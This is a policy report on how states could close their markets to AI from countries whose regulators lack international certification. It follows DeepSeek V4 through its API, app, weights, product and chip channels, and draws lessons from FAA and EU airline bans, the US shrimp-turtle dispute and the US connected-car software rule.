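# How a state could deny market access to AI from uncertified jurisdictions

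## The proposal, and the points at which AI enters a market

Jurisdictional certification is a proposed way to govern artificial intelligence across borders. An international body would judge whether each country's AI regulator meets a common standard, and the countries that pass would close their markets to AI from the countries that fail. No state yet runs such a scheme for AI, but governments already have most of the tools it would need: import rules, blocks on websites and payments, orders to app stores, limits on what public agencies buy, and controls on the export of computer chips. Each is a lever, a legal or technical tool that a state can use to shut out foreign AI or put pressure on the country it comes from.

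### The certification scheme

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would write standards together with national regulators and then certify countries, not firms or individual AI projects. A country would be certified if it had put the standards into its own law and could reliably enforce them; any other country would be an uncertified jurisdiction. In one version, national law would require licences for models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The scheme would not cover AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

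There is a practical reason for certifying countries. International inspectors inside the leading AI companies would learn how those companies build their models, and the host governments would probably not stand for it. So domestic regulators would inspect the firms, and the IAIO would inspect the regulators. Shipping already works roughly like this. The International Maritime Organization audits states and has no power to punish them, but foreign ports may detain or turn away the ships of a state that does badly. (Aviation has comparable country ratings.)

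A state could also base market access on the model rather than the country. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing every capable model for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks, perhaps through a neutral international agency, and admitting those that pass. Such tests could catch a dangerous model that a country rating would admit because it came from a well-regulated country. A country rating works better when the danger arises during training, before there is a finished model to test.

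Two trade rules would enforce certification. Under the import rule, an importing state (the country that decides whether anyone may sell or use foreign AI on its territory) would ban goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. Under the optional export rule, members would also withhold specialised chips and other inputs from those countries. Trager and colleagues expect such bans to pass the World Trade Organization's necessity test as long as they reduce the risks.

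The wording of the import rule is not fully settled. In a list of members' duties, Trager and colleagues extend the rule to any AI "involved in product development". Read literally, that covers a washing machine that contains no AI but whose engineers used an uncertified chatbot to help write its control software. A working scheme would need an origin rule, a legal test for which country a product, or the AI inside it, counts as coming from.

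Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, distinguishes between basic and strong enforcement. Under basic enforcement, each member chooses whether to adopt the trade bans. Under strong enforcement, a country must write the bans into its own law before it can get a certificate.

The strong form is meant to solve a free-rider problem. Trager and colleagues give no formula, but their argument can be expressed with three quantities. A country that shuts out an uncertified trading partner loses *c* through reduced trade and higher prices, and gains *b* from the pressure its ban adds. Usually *b* is smaller than *c*, because every member shares the benefit of the pressure while the country that acts bears the loss, so each member waits for the others. Under the strong form, a member that keeps its market open to the uncertified partner forfeits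 its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets, which is worth *m*. A member then gains by enforcing whenever *b* + *m* exceeds *c*. Members who wanted to exempt a partner would have to act together to change the rules, which is why Trager and colleagues write that avoiding enforcement becomes the collective-action problem.

The same inequality shows how the arrangement could fail, because *m* depends on who belongs. If a large market leaves, *m* shrinks for everyone who stays, and for some of them it may no longer cover *c*. Trager and colleagues concede that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade, after which the strong agreement would fall back to the basic one, "if it survived at all". They also expect the strong form to need more political will at the start. Someone must also withdraw the certificate from a member that passes the ban into law but doesn't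 enforce it. If that member is large, the decision will be about as unpleasant as imposing any other sanction, so some of the free-riding would happen on the IAIO's board instead.

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could begin with a partial consensus on minimum standards. No such consensus exists yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions and draw on the same few international reference points, but differ on nearly everything else. Seventeen define the class of models they regulate, but only the European Union and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself and add a numerical trigger. The IAIO's licensing rules would depend on a threshold of this kind.

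Software is also harder to control than physical products, as Trager and colleagues admit in one sentence of their passage on import bans. The remedy they name is that export control frameworks will have to keep evolving. That leaves most of the practical work undone, because an AI model may never pass through customs, where officers can inspect physical goods such as phones.

### One model in five forms

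DeepSeek V4 is a convenient model to follow from developer to user, because it reaches people in almost every way a model can. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of it in April 2026, in a large version (Pro) and a smaller one (Flash), and has updated it since. If China were uncertified, an importing state that had joined the scheme would look for chokepoints, which are firms or places under its authority that the product must pass through.

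DeepSeek can offer its model as a remote service, keeping it on its own computers while a customer's software sends requests through an API, a connection made for that purpose. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 preview now available with open source access* (2026) reported that the API is compatible with OpenAI's and Anthropic's interface standards, so a programmer who already uses either American company's API can switch with little work. The obvious chokepoint is the provider, which can geoblock, or refuse users who appear to be in a particular country. But a state can compel a foreign provider to do this only if the provider has something to lose there, such as an office or paying customers. Otherwise, the state must turn to the internet and payment companies on its own soil.

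An American case shows how quickly, and how crudely, a provider can cut off access. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30 (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). This was an export order. An importing state would have an easier task, because it would sort users by location rather than nationality, and an internet address shows roughly where a user is.

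The legal puzzle behind the order also applies to imports, though. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who prompts a hosted model receives an answer but not the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the source code. American export regulators had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside their rules. A ban on importing "goods" would leave much the same gap, so the importing state would have to write its ban to cover services as well.

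**An app.** DeepSeek also offers V4 through its own app. The chokepoint is the app store, in practice Apple's or Google's, which can drop an app in one country while keeping it everywhere else. But app stores don't control DeepSeek's website, which offers the same model in a browser. Other developers can also rebuild the app. On November 13, 2026, DeepSeek opened a full set of application APIs, and Yicai's *DeepSeek发布全家桶应用API* (2026), a Chinese business news item, noted that developers could use them to make a one-to-one copy of the DeepSeek app. A ban that names a single app would not cover the copies.

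**Downloaded weights.** V4 is an open-weight model, so anyone may download, run and modify it. The Pro version is 865 gigabytes and Flash is 160, and both are under the MIT licence, which also allows commercial use (Willison 2026, *DeepSeek V4*). An office connection of one gigabit per second can download the larger file in about two hours, and an ordinary external hard drive can hold it. During the download, the chokepoint is the site that hosts the file, chiefly Hugging Face, an online library of models. Afterwards, no single firm stands between the model and its user. Pro needs expensive hardware, so many users will rent that hardware from a cloud provider, which a state can give orders to. But a company with its own servers needs neither DeepSeek nor the cloud, and state action against DeepSeek will not disable the company's copy.

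**A component in another product.** DeepSeek (2026) advertises that V4 works inside coding agents, programs that write software for a user, including Anthropic's Claude Code. A product with an American brand may therefore run on a Chinese model. The chokepoint is the company that sells the finished product, because it has an address in the importing state and ought to know which models the product contains.

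The state may soon lose track of a model's origin, because a developer can train V4's weights further to produce a derivative, or train a different model on V4's outputs, which is called distillation. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, give the example of Nemotron, a family of models from the American chip company Nvidia that has long relied heavily on DeepSeek models in its training. When the Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek in civilian federal procurement in October 2026, Brand and Lambert could not tell whether the order would also cover Nemotron. A provenance test, which checks statistically whether one model derives from another, might establish the link, but the origin rule would still have to define how much foreign ancestry makes a model foreign.

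Trager and colleagues draw on the timber trade, where certifiers follow wood from owner to owner because nobody can tell a certified plank from an uncertified one by looking at it. They note that certified and uncertified digital goods can also look alike, although developers can mark a file's ownership and guard it against tampering. These measures help with honest suppliers, but a firm that wants to hide where its model came from has little reason to keep the mark.

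**The chips that trained it.** Users never handle these chips, and a state would withhold them from the developer's country instead of stopping the model at its own border. Control lies with the chipmakers, above all Nvidia, and the governments that license their exports. A state without a chip industry can do little here on its own. The threat also takes time to have an effect, since a country that has lost its supply keeps the chips it already owns. A later draft treaty would also allow chip sales to members and refuse them to everyone else. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, which is part of that draft, puts the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years.

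Accounts conflict over which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, from unnamed sources, of diversion, which means moving exported goods to a buyer or country they were not licensed for. According to the report, data centres in countries where Nvidia could legally sell its Blackwell chips installed them and passed inspection, and then someone dismantled the machines and shipped them to China. In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, and V4 was the next model it released. But Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* states that DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese Ascend chips. Huawei, which makes those chips, confirmed that V4 is compatible with them, but that is consistent with both accounts,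 because a developer can train a model on one make of chip and run it on another.

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official would not say how the government knew, but said it expected DeepSeek to remove the technical signs of American chips. If DeepSeek did so, an importing state that received only the finished model would struggle to determine which chips were used to train it.

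### Four questions for every case

How well a method of denying market access works depends on who must enforce the ban, whether they can tell where the AI came from, how hard the ban is to evade, and what the importing state loses by imposing it.

The answers vary a good deal even for V4. A state can easily instruct two app stores, and an app called DeepSeek is easy to recognise. Instructing thousands of software sellers is harder, particularly if some of them do not know which model a supplier's product uses. Evasion depends on the user as much as on the tool. A casual user may give up when an app disappears, while a firm with engineers can download the weights. A state that bans a cheap and capable foreign model takes it away from its own businesses first. In the summer of 2026, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the American government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models,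 which American firms use widely, as Just Security reports. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined them later.

Governments have used all of these tools on AI or similar products, but seldom for the reason Trager and colleagues propose. In most cases they excluded a product because of the seller's nationality, a security risk or a breach of domestic law. Outside a few fields such as aviation, they did not assess the quality of the foreign regulator. Most of these cases can therefore show whether the individual tools work, for example whether an app store obeys an order or whether a buyer can recognise a banned model. They provide much less evidence about whether the whole scheme would work, because that depends on whether a country shut out in this way would go on to build a better regulator.

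## Airlines and shrimp: existing bans that depend on a foreign regulator

Market access already depends on how well a foreign government regulates in two industries, aviation and shrimp, and both schemes are old enough to have a track record. The United States restricts airlines whose home regulator falls short of international standards, and the European Union can ban them altogether. The United States also refuses wild-caught shrimp from countries that do not protect sea turtles about as well as it does. Under both schemes, a company can lose access to a market because of its government's failings, even if it did nothing wrong itself.

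### How the FAA rates a country

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, bars scheduled airlines from flying into another country without that country's permission. A foreign airline therefore needs a permit to enter the United States market, so the country never had to create a separate barrier against badly supervised airlines. Since 1992, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has attached a condition to that permit.

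According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the process begins when a foreign airline applies to the Department of Transportation to fly to the United States or to enter a codeshare, in which an American airline sells seats on the foreign airline's flights under its own flight number. The Department asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator is competent. The FAA then sends a small team of inspectors and an aviation lawyer to that regulator's country, usually for a week.

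The team assesses the regulator, not the airline, using a published checklist of eight elements: the country's aviation law, its operating rules, the structure of the authority, the training of its staff, the guidance they receive, how they issue licences, how they monitor licence holders, and whether they get safety problems fixed. The standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, rather than from American regulations. A country that fails one element fails the assessment. Before the FAA settles on a failing grade, it holds "final discussions", where the country can show what it has fixed since the visit. The FAA then publishes the result as Category 1 (meets the standards) or Category 2 (does not meet them).

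Category 2 is closer to a freeze than a ban. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a Category 2 country's airlines that already fly to the United States may continue at current levels under closer inspection, but may not expand or change their services. If none of its airlines fly there yet, none may start. American airlines must also remove their flight numbers from flights run by that country's airlines. The rating does not affect the country's domestic flights or its flights to third countries.

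In 2022 the FAA tried to start the freeze earlier, as soon as it told a country of its concerns and before any reassessment. It suspended that policy in August 2024 after receiving questions about it, and asked for public comment in *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024).

The FAA believes its ratings improve foreign regulators. Its first assessments found two-thirds of the authorities deficient, but by 2022 some 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, and the FAA cited this change in the Federal Register (2022) as broad evidence that the programme works. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, since 2013, the FAA has dropped a country from the list once its airlines have no American business and its regulator has stopped dealing with the FAA. Some of the deficient authorities may therefore have left the list without improving. The FAA's *International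 Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) has 84 entries in its April 2025 ratings, and only four are in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the authority shared by a group of Eastern Caribbean states.

### The European list

The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission can ban a single airline or, if a country's aviation authority has proved unable to do its job, every airline that authority certifies. A country-wide ban covers even airlines that the list does not name, because the Commission may not know of them all. It also stops the owners of a banned airline from getting back into Europe by founding a new one under the same regulator.

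Most airlines on the EU Air Safety List are now banned because their national regulator's oversight is deficient. In June 2026 the list covered 154 airlines, according to Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026). Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* reported that 126 of them came from 16 countries with deficient oversight.

A committee of experts from all the member states advises on each change. It can decide by qualified majority, but EUbusiness notes that it has so far backed every ban and every removal unanimously. This is only mildly encouraging for an AI certification board, because most of the countries under a full ban are small trading partners and Europe loses little by banning their airlines.

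Countries do get off the list, sometimes very slowly. In June 2026 the European Commission removed all airlines certified in Kyrgyzstan, which its *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) attributes to two decades of progress in the country's safety oversight. An airline can also have its full ban lifted before its regulator is cleared. The Commission banned TAAG, Angola's national airline, in 2007 and all other Angolan carriers in 2008, then moved TAAG off the list of full bans in 2009.

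American and European ratings sometimes differ, even though both rest on ICAO standards. Suriname was in the FAA's Category 1 in April 2025, but the Commission has since banned every airline certified there, according to EU Reporter's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*. The FAA and the Commission may have used different evidence or assessed Suriname's regulator at different times. A single certifying body like the one Trager and colleagues propose would spare countries conflicting ratings, but its mistakes would apply in every member's market.

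Passengers help to enforce the European list. In a survey that the Commission published with the June update, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. They have good reason to avoid one because their own safety is at stake, but someone who uses an uncertified chatbot to tidy up a spreadsheet may not feel personally at risk, particularly if regulators are worried that somebody else will use the same model to plan a cyberattack.

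### Mexico, 2021 to 2023

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021 and found that it fell short of ICAO standards in several areas. It never published the details (Travel Weekly, *FAA restores top safety rating for Mexico's civil aviation*). Mexico amended its civil aviation law in May 2021 in response to the audit, according to Holland & Knight's *Mexico Updates Civil Aviation Law After U.S. Audit* (2021), but the FAA still moved the country to Category 2 on May 25 (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*, 2021).

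After the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines could continue their existing US flights but could not add routes. Delta had to remove its code from flights operated by its partner Aeromexico, though Aeromexico could keep its code on Delta's flights (AIN's *FAA Downgrades Mexico’s Safety Rating to Category 2* (2021) explains the asymmetry). Flight data in Cranky Flier's *The Handcuffs Are Off, Mexican Airlines Can Grow Again* show that Volaris and Viva, two low-cost airlines that had been expanding quickly in the United States, leveled off there while they kept growing elsewhere.

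Volaris still put bigger planes on its American routes, going from roughly 175 seats per departure before the pandemic to more than 200. Travel Weekly implies that the downgrade ruled this out, which seems inconsistent with the data. A likely explanation is that Volaris could not add new aircraft to its FAA approval, as ch-aviation reported at the time, but could reassign larger ones that the FAA had already approved.

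Estimates of the cost vary. AirInsight reported that by autumn 2022 a Mexican study had put lost revenue at about $450 million, and the pilots' union was complaining that more than 70 new aircraft could not fly to the United States. In June 2023 the head of Mexico's air transport chamber told Skift (2023) that the loss exceeded $1 billion, though she represented companies that wanted the government to act faster. Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023) calculated from traffic data that the three main Mexican airlines' share of the market between the two countries fell from 32% before the downgrade to about 27% in the first half of 2023. Some of that fall may be due to the 2020 collapse of another Mexican airline, Interjet, depending on the date of the "before" figure.

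The downgrade hurt Mexico's airlines, but only the government could fix the problem, and it was slow to do so. Mexico had recovered from an earlier downgrade in four months, according to AirInsight. This time the government predicted success by the end of 2022 but missed that date. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety* reported that the country had failed a technical review after seven FAA reviews since the downgrade. The FAA restored Category 1 on September 14, 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade. By then it had sent experts to Mexico several times to help, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

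Exclusion led to a better rating, but the conditions were favourable. Mexico wanted to pass, and the FAA was willing to teach it how. The United States also lost very little, because American airlines picked up passengers that Mexican airlines could not carry. A state that shut out a popular AI model would lose more unless its own developers could fill the gap at a similar price.

Airlines can also get around these bans legally through a wet lease, in which they hire an aircraft together with its crew. The FAA lets an airline from a Category 2 country open new services this way if the lessor is a properly supervised American carrier or an approved one from a Category 1 country. The EU has a similar exception, and the leased plane may carry the banned airline's branding.

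On June 30, 2020, the UK Civil Aviation Authority suspended Pakistan International Airlines' permission to fly to Britain, after the EU's aviation safety agency had withdrawn the airline's safety certificate. (This action was against one airline and did not involve the EU's list.) By August 14, about six weeks later, the airline again had permission to fly from Islamabad to Birmingham and Manchester, on aircraft chartered from Hi Fly, an EU carrier.

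The ban still serves its purpose despite the exception, because the plane and crew now answer to a regulator that the importing state trusts, and only the brand is foreign. The reverse is true when an American cloud company hosts DeepSeek's weights, because American regulators have jurisdiction over the operator but the model is still DeepSeek's.

### Shrimp and turtles

Shrimp trawlers also catch sea turtles, which drown if they cannot surface. A turtle excluder device is a grid inside the net. Shrimp pass between the bars, and turtles slide out through an opening. The United States began to require the devices on its own trawlers in the late 1980s, and in 1989 Congress passed Section 609 of Public Law 101-162 to press foreign fleets to use them too.

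Section 609 bans imports of shrimp caught with gear that may harm sea turtles, unless the State Department certifies the harvesting country. The department must renew certifications by May 1 each year. A country can qualify by showing that its turtle protection rules and its boats' rate of accidentally catching turtles are comparable to those of the United States. It can also qualify if fishing for shrimp in its waters poses no threat to turtles, for example because the water is too cold for them.

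Every shipment needs a declaration, form DS-2031, whether or not the exporting country is certified. Shrimp from an uncertified country can enter if the exporter declares on this form that they were farmed, or that they were caught without endangering turtles, for instance by using excluder devices in a fishery that the State Department has approved, such as Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery. An official of the exporting country's government must also sign, so the United States is relying on the word of a government whose overall programme it has not certified.

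India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization in 1996, after an American court ordered the government to apply it worldwide, not just to the Caribbean and western Atlantic. Import bans generally violate the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's agreement on goods, so the case depended on the exceptions in GATT's Article XX. To qualify, a ban must serve one of the purposes the article lists, here the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. The state must also not apply it in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

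The first panel of judges ruled that a country could not make market access depend on the exporting country's policies. In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed that finding, reasoning that such conditions are a common feature of the measures Article XX exists to allow. It also held that turtles are an exhaustible resource, that they migrate through American waters, and that the ban was reasonably related to protecting them. The ruling is important for AI certification, which would also ban goods because of how they were made. A washing machine that an uncertified model helped to design may be identical to one designed without it, just as a frozen shrimp caught in a net without an excluder device may be identical to one caught with the device.

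The United States lost the case anyway, because of how it had run the scheme. It had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, without considering whether a different one might protect turtles equally well in their waters. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no comparable effort with the four complainants. It had given Caribbean countries three years to adapt but the complainants about four months. Countries that applied for a certificate got no hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal.

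The Appellate Body also objected that the United States was turning away shrimp caught with excluder devices merely because the boats had fished in an uncertified country's waters. The AI proposal could face the same objection because it rates only countries, so a developer that meets the standard could still be denied market access if its country is uncertified.

The State Department rewrote its guidelines in 1999. A foreign programme now only had to be comparable in effectiveness to the American one, applicants got a proper procedure, and shipments of shrimp caught with excluder devices could enter from uncertified countries. The United States also joined talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia complained again, and in October 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban on condition that the United States kept negotiating in good faith, whether or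 not the talks produced an agreement.

An AI scheme could copy those repairs, but the precedent would not fully cover it. The conservation exception only requires a measure to be one "relating to" conservation. An import ban on AI would more likely rely on the exception for human life and health, which requires the measure to be necessary, and that is harder to prove. Services, including models that customers use remotely, come under a separate agreement.

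The shrimp ban has changed what some governments do. Thailand required excluder devices and won certification by the end of 1996, although it continued with the lawsuit. Such rules are harder to enforce than to pass, because a fisherman who thinks the device is losing him shrimp can sew its opening shut, so American inspectors visit foreign fleets to check the nets. After such inspections, the State Department withdrew Mexico's certification in 2010 and restored it later that year. It suspended Mexico's certification again in the spring of 2021, a few weeks before the FAA's downgrade.

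False declarations are harder to catch, because no one can tell from a frozen shrimp what sort of net caught it. In 2014 the campaign group Oceana DNA-tested 143 shrimp products from American shops and restaurants and found that about 30% were misdescribed, often as wild when they were farmed. Oceana checked what sellers told customers, not what importers declared, so its figure doesn't estimate fraud at the border. It does suggest that false claims about how shrimp were produced can reach consumers.

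### What AI lacks

Officials can't tell by inspecting an aircraft whether its home regulator trains its inspectors, or by inspecting a shrimp what kind of net caught it. They get that information from visits abroad and from documents. But a ban is easier to enforce because aircraft and shrimp have to arrive somewhere, and an officer there can ask for the document and turn them away if it is missing. Some forms of AI share some of these features.

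| Form of AI | Physical object | Point of entry | Document that travels with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service | None; only requests and answers cross the border | No equivalent of a port; the state must act through the provider or the network | None at present, though a state could license the provider as it licenses an airline |
| App | None | The app store, but users can go to the website instead | A store listing, which names the developer but may not name the model |
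| Downloaded weights | None needed, though a drive can hold the file | The hosting site for the first download, and nothing for later copies | A licence and a description, which anyone can remove |
| Component of another product | Sometimes, as with a phone or a car | Customs for hardware; for software, only the seller | Only if every supplier passes on a statement of the models it used |
| Chips used in training | Yes | Ports and the exporting country's border | An export licence, which does not identify the models that the chips will train |

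Of the ways to supply AI from abroad, a remote service is most like an airline. The provider has to keep serving the market, so a state can hurt it immediately by withdrawing permission. But an airline applies before its first flight and cannot land a plane in secret, whereas a foreign AI provider can start answering requests from a new country without asking anyone there. The importing state would have to require a licence and look for providers operating without one.

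A freeze like Category 2 might hurt an AI provider more than it hurt Volaris. A route to Los Angeles is still valuable after 28 months, while a model that old has usually lost most of its customers to newer ones. To enforce such a freeze, however, the state would have to know when the provider changed its model. The FAA keeps a list of the aircraft it has approved for each airline, but an AI provider can replace the model behind an API overnight, and customers may notice only that the answers have improved.

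Downloaded weights, by contrast, need not change, so a regulator could tie a certificate to the file using a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that identifies it. This would be more reliable than a shrimp declaration, because anyone could check that the certificate and the file belonged together. But the certificate would cover only that exact file. If a developer trained the weights even a little further, the hash would change and the new model would be uncertified.

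## Car software, drones and Xinjiang goods: American import bans based on origin

The United States already bans some products because of the software inside them. From model year 2027, carmakers may not sell Americans a car whose communication or self-driving software comes from a company under Chinese or Russian control. Officials can't tell who wrote a car's software by looking at the car, so they rely on a signed declaration from the carmaker. Two other bans work differently. The government refuses radio approval to foreign-made drones, and customs officers presume that goods linked to China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour until the importer proves otherwise.

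### What the car rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), which contains the connected-vehicle rule, relies on a 2019 executive order. The order lets the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, forbid dealings in information technology that comes from listed foreign adversaries and poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The list has six entries, but the connected-vehicle rule applies only to China and Russia.

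The bureau argues that the Chinese and Russian governments can compel carmakers and their suppliers to cooperate with the security services, which could then collect data from American cars or interfere with them remotely. As in the certification proposal, a company loses market access because of the legal system it operates under. But the bureau is worried about a government's power over companies, not lax regulation, so China could not get its carmakers readmitted by writing stricter safety rules. When one commenter called the threats hypothetical, the bureau conceded that many of them are "forward-looking".

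The rule covers only two car systems. The bureau first considered six, including battery management and driver assistance, but shortened the list after companies urged it to. One of the two is the connectivity system, the hardware and software that handle radio signals above 450 megahertz, such as mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. The other is the automated driving system, which can do all the driving by itself, though the rule covers only its software. The rule excludes laser sensors, satellite navigation receivers and vehicles above 10,000 pounds. A ban on any AI "involved in product development", as Trager and colleagues put it, would have no such limits.

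The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030, because replacing parts takes longer than replacing code. A third ban, also from model year 2027, bars carmakers under Chinese or Russian control from selling connected cars in the United States, even if they build the cars there and buy all the covered parts and software from American suppliers.

### Who counts as Chinese

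The origin rule applies to software designed, developed, manufactured or supplied by anyone "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" China or Russia.

A company meets the test if it is incorporated in China or has its headquarters or main place of business there. So does a person who lives in China or is a Chinese citizen, unless they are also an American citizen or permanent resident. Agents acting on the Chinese government's orders count too. The hardest cases are companies based elsewhere but controlled by Chinese owners. Control can come from a majority or "dominant minority" of the votes, seats on the board, a contract or an informal arrangement, and it counts whether or not the owner has ever used it.

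Car software usually has many authors in many countries. Before the bureau finished the rule, the suppliers' association Mema asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code", according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The final rule partly resolves this. Software does not count as Chinese solely because some of its engineers are Chinese citizens. A German company can therefore employ a Chinese programmer in Munich, but if it gives the same work to a subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai, the software counts as Chinese.

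Ford develops the software for its Lincoln Nautilus in the United States but installs it in China, which Ford said was enough to require government approval. It requested a specific authorisation, which is a licence to do something the rule otherwise forbids. *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still described Ford as having requested one on December 1, 2026, about a month before the company expected to start importing the 2027 model. The bureau does not publish its decisions, so it may already have made one.

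That secrecy makes two other cases hard to interpret. Volvo Cars and Polestar are both Swedish, and the Chinese company Geely owns a majority of each. Volvo Cars (2026) announced in May that it had received an authorisation after talks with American officials about its governance, technology and data security. *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* (Mannes and Shepardson) reports that the Commerce Department refused Polestar one a month later. The refusal covers the Polestar 3, which Volvo builds at its South Carolina factory.

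Volvo may have offered better safeguards. It also had more political weight, with over 2,000 factory jobs in South Carolina and 281 dealers in 48 states, while Polestar made only 6% of its sales in the United States. Outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered. In the shrimp dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body objected that the United States gave rejected applicants no written reasons. The United States would probably defend the car rule under a separate national security exception, but a state that claims to apply one common standard to AI would struggle to explain two unpublished decisions like these.

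Polestar said it would not appeal. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts estimated that about $250 million of 2027 revenue was at risk, roughly 5% of group sales, according to Transport Topics' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models*. The United States gave up little in this case, because Polestar's American sales were already weak. Companies that have to rearrange their supply chains bear the wider costs. General Motors, for example, has given some suppliers until 2027 to remove Chinese parts.

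The rule has also led one foreign government to act, though not in the way Trager and colleagues hope. The Italian tyremaker Pirelli warned that the United States might ban one of its products because of a large Chinese shareholder. The Italian government then limited the number of directors that shareholder could appoint, which changed who controlled the company without requiring Italy to change how it regulates tyres. Congress may tighten the test further. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) describes a bill with ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China. A fixed percentage would be easier to apply than "dominant minority", but owners could sell just enough shares to get below it.

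### What the carmaker has to declare

Carmakers mostly police their own compliance with the rule. For each model year, a carmaker must send the bureau a Declaration of Conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that this duty applies whenever the software's supply chain has a foreign link. A carmaker that buys software from a Japanese supplier must therefore file a declaration, even though the rule does not ban that software.

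In the declaration, the carmaker identifies the cars and certifies that their covered software does not come from anyone under Chinese or Russian control. It also certifies that it has investigated its supply chain and holds documents to support this certification. For every proprietary addition to the software, those documents must show at least the author, the time, the component and the supplier. An authorised officer or employee signs the declaration, and knowingly making a false statement in it is a crime.

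An earlier draft would have required carmakers to submit a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components and where they came from. Companies objected to the work and to handing over trade secrets. The final version requires carmakers only to keep the evidence for ten years, and a supplier with trade secrets can send its documents directly to the bureau.

The bureau may check a declaration, but the rule does not require it to, and no government engineer has to examine the code. The bureau can demand further information, require reports under oath and issue subpoenas. Carmakers can hire outside assessors, provided these are not under Chinese or Russian control, and the bureau can make an outside assessment a condition of an authorisation. The rule therefore works best against large companies with an American address and a lot to lose. Model year 2027 is the first it covers,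 so the bureau has had little time to catch anyone lying.

The bans apply only to carmakers that act "knowingly", but that includes carmakers that had reason to know or deliberately avoided finding out. Otherwise, a carmaker could protect itself by never asking its suppliers where their software came from.

Updates are less of a problem for declarations than for certificates tied to a specific file by its hash. A carmaker does not have to file again just because it updates its software. If it finds that the software no longer qualifies, it has 30 days to stop selling it and apply for an authorisation. An importing state could treat an AI provider the same way, letting it update its model without a new declaration as long as the model still came from a permitted source.

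But a model's origin is harder to document than a program's. The bureau notes that a company buying a self-driving system probably doesn't know all the data used to train it, and that no single line of code determines how such a system reacts. The buyer can record which company supplied the model but may be unable to find out whether that company trained it on a Chinese model's outputs.

The bureau can spare companies some of this paperwork through general authorisations, which allow a whole class of transactions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorization No. 1 (Amended)* (2026) covers limited uses. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations* describes another, which sets up a registry of approved suppliers and products that carmakers could use without applying for a specific authorisation. An AI scheme might need a similar registry, because otherwise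 every hospital or software company using the same model would have to investigate it separately.

### Open-source and older software

The rule exempts open-source software, which it defines as software whose complete human-readable source code anyone may use, modify and redistribute. The exemption ends if someone modifies the software for proprietary purposes and keeps the new version private. Carmakers could hardly build a modern car without open-source code, much of which has contributors in China.

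An open-weight model fits this definition badly, because nobody can read its weights as instructions and developers often don't publish the training data or training code. The bureau could decide that published weights qualify, but most commercial users would still lose the exemption because they fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and don't publish the result. An importing state that copied the car rule for AI would have to write a separate definition for weights.

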